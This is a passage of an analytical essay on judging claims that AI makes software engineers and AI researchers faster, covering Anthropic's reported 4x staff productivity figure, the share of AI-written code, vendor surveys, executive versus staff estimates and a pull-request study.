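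The card states these limits without the elasticity behind them, but a simple model gives an idea of its size. Suppose progress rises as a fixed power of staff productivity:

progress multiplier = (productivity multiplier)^k

If a 40x gain is needed to double the speed of progress, *k* is about 0.19. A 4x gain then speeds up progress by about 1.3x, or roughly 16 months' worth in a year.

| True productivity gain | Progress if k = 0.19 | Progress if k = 0.5 |
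|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 1.08x | 1.2x |
| 2.7x (4x divided by 1.5) | 1.2x | 1.6x |
| 4x | 1.3x | 2x |
| 40x | 2x | 6.3x |

If *k* is 0.19, progress speeds up by 1.3x if staff are right about the 4x gain and by 1.2x if they exaggerate by half, so the error hardly matters. If *k* is 0.5, a 4x gain doubles the pace, and an error of that size could decide whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. The elasticity is therefore at least as important as the accuracy of the survey. Redwood Research asks how far Anthropic endorses the 4x figure, since the company says in the card only that it takes the figure seriously and that it matches internal experience.

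In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. This is compatible with staff saying they produce four times as much, because it doesn't rule out a smaller acceleration, such as 1.3x. The two figures also have different baselines. Staff compared Mythos Preview with having no AI, but an acceleration is a change from the earlier pace of progress, to which earlier versions of Claude had already contributed. If staff had already reached 2x, moving to 4x would be only one more doubling, which speeds up progress by about 1.14x in the model above.

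When individuals work faster, their output can also pile up at the next stage. According to O'Reilly, Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that writing code and tests rarely slowed her team any more, and that checking, code review and security had become the bottlenecks. An engineer there could truthfully report a large gain in coding speed while the team's releases sped up much less.

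The evidence that AI did not cause the acceleration also has weaknesses. Anthropic tracks its models with a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as it had before, depending on where the earlier period ends. Anthropic attributes the acceleration to advances by human researchers, mainly because the people involved said in interviews that AI had not helped them significantly. It calls these interviews its most direct evidence but also the evidence it is least able to substantiate publicly, although outside reviewers have seen more detail.

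Like the productivity surveys, those interviews ask staff to judge what they would have achieved without AI. People may remember an insight as their own and forget the AI-written code that let them test it. Anyone who doubts the 4x figure should be equally wary of the interviews, unless the private evidence includes records of who did what.

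## Judging executives' claims of faster work

Executives' claims that AI has made their company faster usually rest on staff estimates, counts of activity such as merged code, or the share of code that AI wrote. Averaging many staff estimates cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but not a tendency to overestimate that most of them share. Activity counts avoid this problem because they come from records, but they can rise without the company getting more useful work done. The share of code that AI wrote doesn't measure speed.

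### How much of the code AI writes

Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, and Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) reports that Google's share was a little over a quarter in October 2024, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke of "70, 80, 90 percent" in September 2025.

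Such figures show that engineers use AI a great deal and accept much of what it produces, but not how much time it saves them. Suppose coding takes 30% of an engineer's time and AI halves it. Her total time falls by 15%, a speedup of 1.18x, whether AI wrote a tenth of the lines or nine-tenths. In general,

speed multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 − c × s)

where *c* is the share of her time that coding took before AI and *s* is the fraction of that coding time AI saves.

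| Share of time spent coding | AI halves coding time | AI cuts coding time by 80% | Coding takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 1.09x | 1.15x | 1.19x |
| 30% | 1.18x | 1.32x | 1.43x |
| 50% | 1.33x | 1.67x | 2x |

SiliconANGLE's *Devs are spending only 16% of their time coding* (2026) reports the 16% figure from Atlassian, which sells software for planning and tracking developers' work. Coding agents can also help with tests, documentation and finding bugs, so the true speedup can be higher than the last column shows. But an executive who claims such gains needs evidence about that other work, which the share of code doesn't provide.

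AI can write most of the code without saving time if checking it takes as long as writing it by hand. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers used AI on most of the tasks where it was allowed, and those tasks took longer.

The share also doesn't show how much code the company produces. Suppose a team used to write 1,000 lines a week by hand, and AI now writes 80% of its code. If people still write 1,000 lines, AI adds 4,000 and the total is five times what it was. If the total is still 1,000 lines, AI has replaced 800 lines that people used to write. Wordy code raises the share too. If AI builds half of a product's features but uses twice as many lines for each, it writes two-thirds of the code.

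Much AI-written code seems to replace code people would have written anyway, judging by figures for programmers in general. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* cites an estimate that AI generated 29% to 30% of US contributors' Python functions by the end of 2024. If none of those functions had replaced human-written ones, output would have risen by about 40%. The research behind the 29% to 30% estimate associates AI adoption with a 3.6% increase in code contributions per quarter. The comparison is rough because functions and contributions are different units.

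Outsiders also have difficulty checking a company's reported share of AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a search for traces of AI in merged pull requests from 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By the end of the study period, 17% of the pull requests had such traces. This doesn't refute Anthropic's 80%, because the search misses AI use that leaves no trace, counts pull requests instead of lines, and covers many other organizations. The true share of pull requests involving AI is probably higher than 17%, since the same search found no traces in early 2024 and seems unlikely to produce many false positives.

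### Two surveys from companies that sell developer tools

Harness (2026), which sells software for testing and releasing code, commissioned a survey of 700 engineers and managers at large companies in five countries. Of the engineering leaders surveyed, 89% said developers had become more productive since adopting AI coding tools. But 81% of all respondents said developers were spending more time on code review, and 28% said the increase was more than 30%.

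The press release doesn't make clear who the 81% are. In Harness' *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2026), a blog post about the survey, the company's Trevor Stuart describes them as "those same leaders". If both percentages refer to the same group, at least 70% of leaders gave both answers (89 + 81 − 100). The answers are compatible because a team that writes more code has more to review. Suppose a developer used to spend ten hours a week coding and five reviewing. If AI cuts her coding to five hours and raises her reviewing to eight, she saves two hours, but she saves nothing if her reviewing rises to ten. Most of the leaders' answers give only the direction of each change, so they don't show which case is more common.

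Harness also reports that developers spend about 31% of their time on "invisible work", which includes reviewing AI-generated code, fixing bugs and switching between tools. Developers fixed bugs and switched tools before AI, and Harness gives no earlier figure, so we don't know how much of the 31% is due to AI.

The leaders' confidence in their own data isn't reassuring, because while 89% said their current metrics accurately reflect AI's impact, 94% said the same metrics leave out important factors such as technical debt and the time people spend validating code. Stuart also describes a customer that was proud of its rising counts of code and closed tasks until he and the customer found that a meaningful share of the AI-generated code had not reached production. He ends the post by describing features that Harness is building to track this, so the company has a commercial interest in the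 problem it found.

*AI Coding Tools Speed Up Work But Fuel 'Performative Productivity' Crisis* (Gupta, 2026) covers Atlassian's 2026 survey of more than 1,500 software practitioners, in which 87% of developers said AI helps them ship work faster, but only 28% noticed less friction in their daily work. The share who reported saving at least ten hours a week fell from 68% in 2025 to 25% in 2026, though InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) gives the 2026 figure as 26%.

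Saving ten hours in a 40-hour week is a speedup of 1.33x. Someone who saves one hour can truthfully say that she ships faster, so the 87% and the 25% don't conflict. The fall from 68% is harder to explain, since the tools improved over the same year. The respondents may differ. According to Atlassian's *AI adoption is rising, but friction persists* (2025), the earlier survey covered 3,500 developers and managers in six countries. Developers may also have started to subtract the time they spend checking AI's work, which 49% put at four hours a week or more in 2026. Or they may now compare their week with last year's, when they already used AI, instead of with a week without it. We can't tell from the surveys how much each of these contributed, but an executive who had quoted the 2025 figure as a measured saving would have trouble explaining the 2026 one.

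Gupta reports that 41% of the developers sometimes use AI more than necessary because they feel expected to. Where this happens, counts of AI use and the share of code that AI writes will both overstate how useful developers find it.

Other surveys by software companies also find widespread optimism. In Jellyfish's *2026 State of Engineering Management Report* (2026), 91% of more than 635 technology executives, managers and engineers said their team had become more productive in the past year. Executives seem less sure about returns. Atlassian's *The State of Teams 2026* (2026) reports that 89% of executives say AI increases speed, but only 6% are sure they have clear examples of an organization-wide return.

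### When executives and staff answer the same question

Section, an AI consulting firm, asked 5,000 white-collar workers how much time AI saves them each week. According to Futurism, 40% of non-managers said it saved them none, compared with 2% of executives. Among executives, 19% said it saved them more than 12 hours, compared with 2% of non-managers.

Everyone was describing their own week, so this large difference doesn't show that executives misjudge their staff. An executive may spend more of the day drafting messages and summarizing documents, which chatbots do quickly. She may also overestimate the time she saves, as METR's programmers did, and nobody timed her to check. The risk is that she assumes AI helps her staff as much as it seems to help her.

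Surveys of workers alone can disagree just as much. The consulting firm BCG found that 42% of frontline employees who regularly use AI save eight hours a week. Slashdot's *CEOs Say AI is Making Work More Efficient* reports that two-thirds of non-managers in the Section survey saved less than two hours or none. BCG's figure leaves out everyone who rarely uses AI, which probably explains part of the difference.

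Economists have also asked executives and employees how AI affects their whole company. In *Firm Data on AI*, nine in ten executives said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. According to a summary of the paper, employees expected 0.9%. The two groups differed more about jobs. Executives expected employment to fall by 0.7%, while employees expected it to rise by 0.5%. The employees answered a separate survey, so this does not compare bosses with their own staff. Most of these executives reported no gain so far, so executives in general are not as optimistic as the engineering leaders Harness surveyed.

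### Executives' beliefs and their revenue

An executive's belief about productivity should fit with what she says about her company's revenue and staff numbers. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 financial executives near the end of 2025. They asked how much AI had changed output per worker, and separately how much it had changed revenue and employment. From the last two answers they calculated

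implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

A firm that credits AI with 2% more revenue and a 1% smaller workforce therefore has an implied gain of 3%.

| | Output per worker, as executives reported it | Implied by their answers on revenue and employment |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, estimated | 1.7% at small firms, 2.1% at large ones | 0.6% on average |
| 2026, expected | 3.0% at small firms, 3.1% at large ones | 1.8% on average |

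Both columns come from the same executives' survey answers, not from company accounts, which don't record AI's contribution. The gap between the columns therefore shows that the executives' beliefs about AI are inconsistent, but we can't tell which belief is wrong.

Baslandze and colleagues think the gains are real but take time to reach revenue, because firms are still learning to use AI and some quality improvements don't raise sales at once. They note that the gains executives reported for 2025 are close to the gains implied for 2026. This fits a delay of about a year, but the 2026 figures are forecasts, so the same optimism could be behind both. Executives may also be more careful about revenue, which they track closely, than about productivity. Fortune (2026) reported that AI was already making workers more productive and that financial results did not yet reflect this, which assumes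 that the higher of the two answers is correct.

An engineering director who claims that AI makes programmers 1.4x as productive and a finance director who claims that it raises company output by 2% could both be right. If programmers do 5% of the company's work, a 1.4x gain in their productivity raises total output by 2% (0.05 × 0.4).

### Checking claims against measured output

A company that counts its programmers' activity will often find a larger gain than one that counts finished products. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang that compared developers who used AI tools with those who didn't.

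| What the researchers counted | Increase with AI | As a multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Coding activity | Up to 180% | Up to 2.8x |
| Projects | 50% | 1.5x |
| Releases | 30% | 1.3x |

AI users released more apps in popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match. The researchers say releases grew less than coding because AI speeds up the human work that follows coding less than the coding itself. An executive could therefore truthfully report 2.8x as much coding while customers received 1.3x as many releases. The 2.8x figure is the highest estimate, so the typical drop between coding and releases may be smaller. The lag in downloads is also weak evidence that the extra apps were worthless, because people have limited time for apps no matter how many apps developers publish.

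Records from CircleCI, whose software automatically builds and tests code, show something similar. O'Reilly reports that the number of these automated runs rose by 59%, while the median team's activity on the main branch, the shared version of the code that holds finished work, fell by 7%. The 59% seems to be an overall figure, so a few very active teams could account for much of the difference.

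A more ambitious claim held up better in another study. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year. The officer chose merged pull requests per engineer per month as the measure. The company gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests but took no part in the analysis.

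Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09x as many. On the officer's measure, which also counts engineers with no output that month, the increase was 2.31x. The company did not meet its target until the tenth month.

The share of the increase caused by AI is harder to estimate. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46x at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. A version that doesn't adjust for each month separately gives 1.72x. Two stricter methods give average effects of only about 1.14x and 1.18x, and chance could explain either. The researchers argue that these methods understate gains that grow with use, because they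 attribute the general rise in output in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI. An executive could correctly say that output had doubled on the chosen measure, but the evidence doesn't show that AI doubled it.

A public target also gives people a reason to inflate the count, for example by splitting one change into several pull requests. The researchers found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and output rose when each developer started using AI, not when the officer announced the target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Pull requests that fixed bugs grew faster (2.6x) than those that added features (2.1x), and the researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. They did not measure the value of the additional code.

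Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. This supports the conjecture by Michels and colleagues that AI helps more with new code, although the newer repositories also used more modern technology.

Reviewers' work also changed, which the count of merged work did not show. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. People still approved about half of all pull requests without comment, but the share on which a reviewer wrote something fell from about 39% to 21%. The company did not reverse merged changes more often, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse, but faults can take longer to appear than the period this study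 covered.

The company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools and encouraged people to experiment. He and colleagues therefore treat their result as closer to an upper limit than to what a typical company should expect.

### Whether managers are better judges

METR's advice to survey managers or productivity researchers instead of workers assumes that these people know things that workers don't. Clawdbytes (2026), summarizing METR's survey, says they may give more grounded estimates of what the organization produces. A manager knows whether a project shipped, whether customers wanted it, and how many people she would otherwise have had to hire. A programmer who finishes her code in half the time may not know that it then waited two weeks for review.

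The economist Nicholas Bloom, quoted in a Fortune (2026) article on workplace AI, gives two possible explanations for the disagreement between bosses and staff. Either employees know best and their bosses have been taken in by the hype, or employees "don't see the full picture". He leans toward the second.

Managers usually don't see how long the work took. The figures that reach them show little of the time spent correcting prompts and reviewing and rewriting AI's output. Staff may also hide this time. In the Harness survey, 54% feared that their employer would use AI data to judge individual performance, and 15% of managers had no concerns about such uses, against 4% of other staff.

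Managers' estimates may not be independent of their staff's. In Atlassian's *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025), managers and their teams reported similar time savings. Both groups may have been right, or managers may have repeated what their teams told them. Managers can also generalize from their own experience of AI. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised managers' output of pull requests by about 86%, the largest increase of any group, probably because many had written little code before. According to the newsletter Platformer, managers feel productive with AI partly because they benefit from being productive.

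METR's advice is therefore better for questions about value than about speed. Managers can probably answer its question about how many more people a team would need without AI, since they already plan hiring. They should answer it for a particular project, before they see their staff's estimates, so that researchers can compare the two. To find out which group is more accurate, researchers would also need recorded times and some measure of the finished work, and none of these surveys collected both.

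### The evidence an executive's claim should come with

What an executive should publish depends on what she is claiming.

| The claim | The evidence that should come with it |
|---|---|
| AI writes 75% of our code | Total code before and after, and how engineers' time divides between coding and other work |
| Our staff are twice as productive | The exact question, who answered it, and recorded times for a sample of the same tasks |
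| We merge twice as much code | Figures for the same people before and after, the size of the changes, and a comparison with people whose AI use did not change |
| We release twice as much | Whether customers use the extra releases, and how often the company has to repair or withdraw them |
| AI raised the company's productivity by 3% | The revenue and staff numbers behind the figure, for a year that has already ended |

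Every claim should also state its baseline, such as work without AI or the company's own pace a year earlier. If executives set a target, they should choose the other measures in advance, including review time and repairs, so that they can't later pick only the ones that improved.

The claim should include the cost. At He and colleagues' company, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Suppose a developer costs the company $12,000 a month. $856 is about 7% of that, so the tool pays for itself if it makes her work about 7% more valuable, before counting the extra time reviewers spend. The company could be right to buy the tool even if AI's true contribution is far below a doubling. But the company would need a much more accurate figure before using the claim to cut staff or promise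 customers earlier releases.
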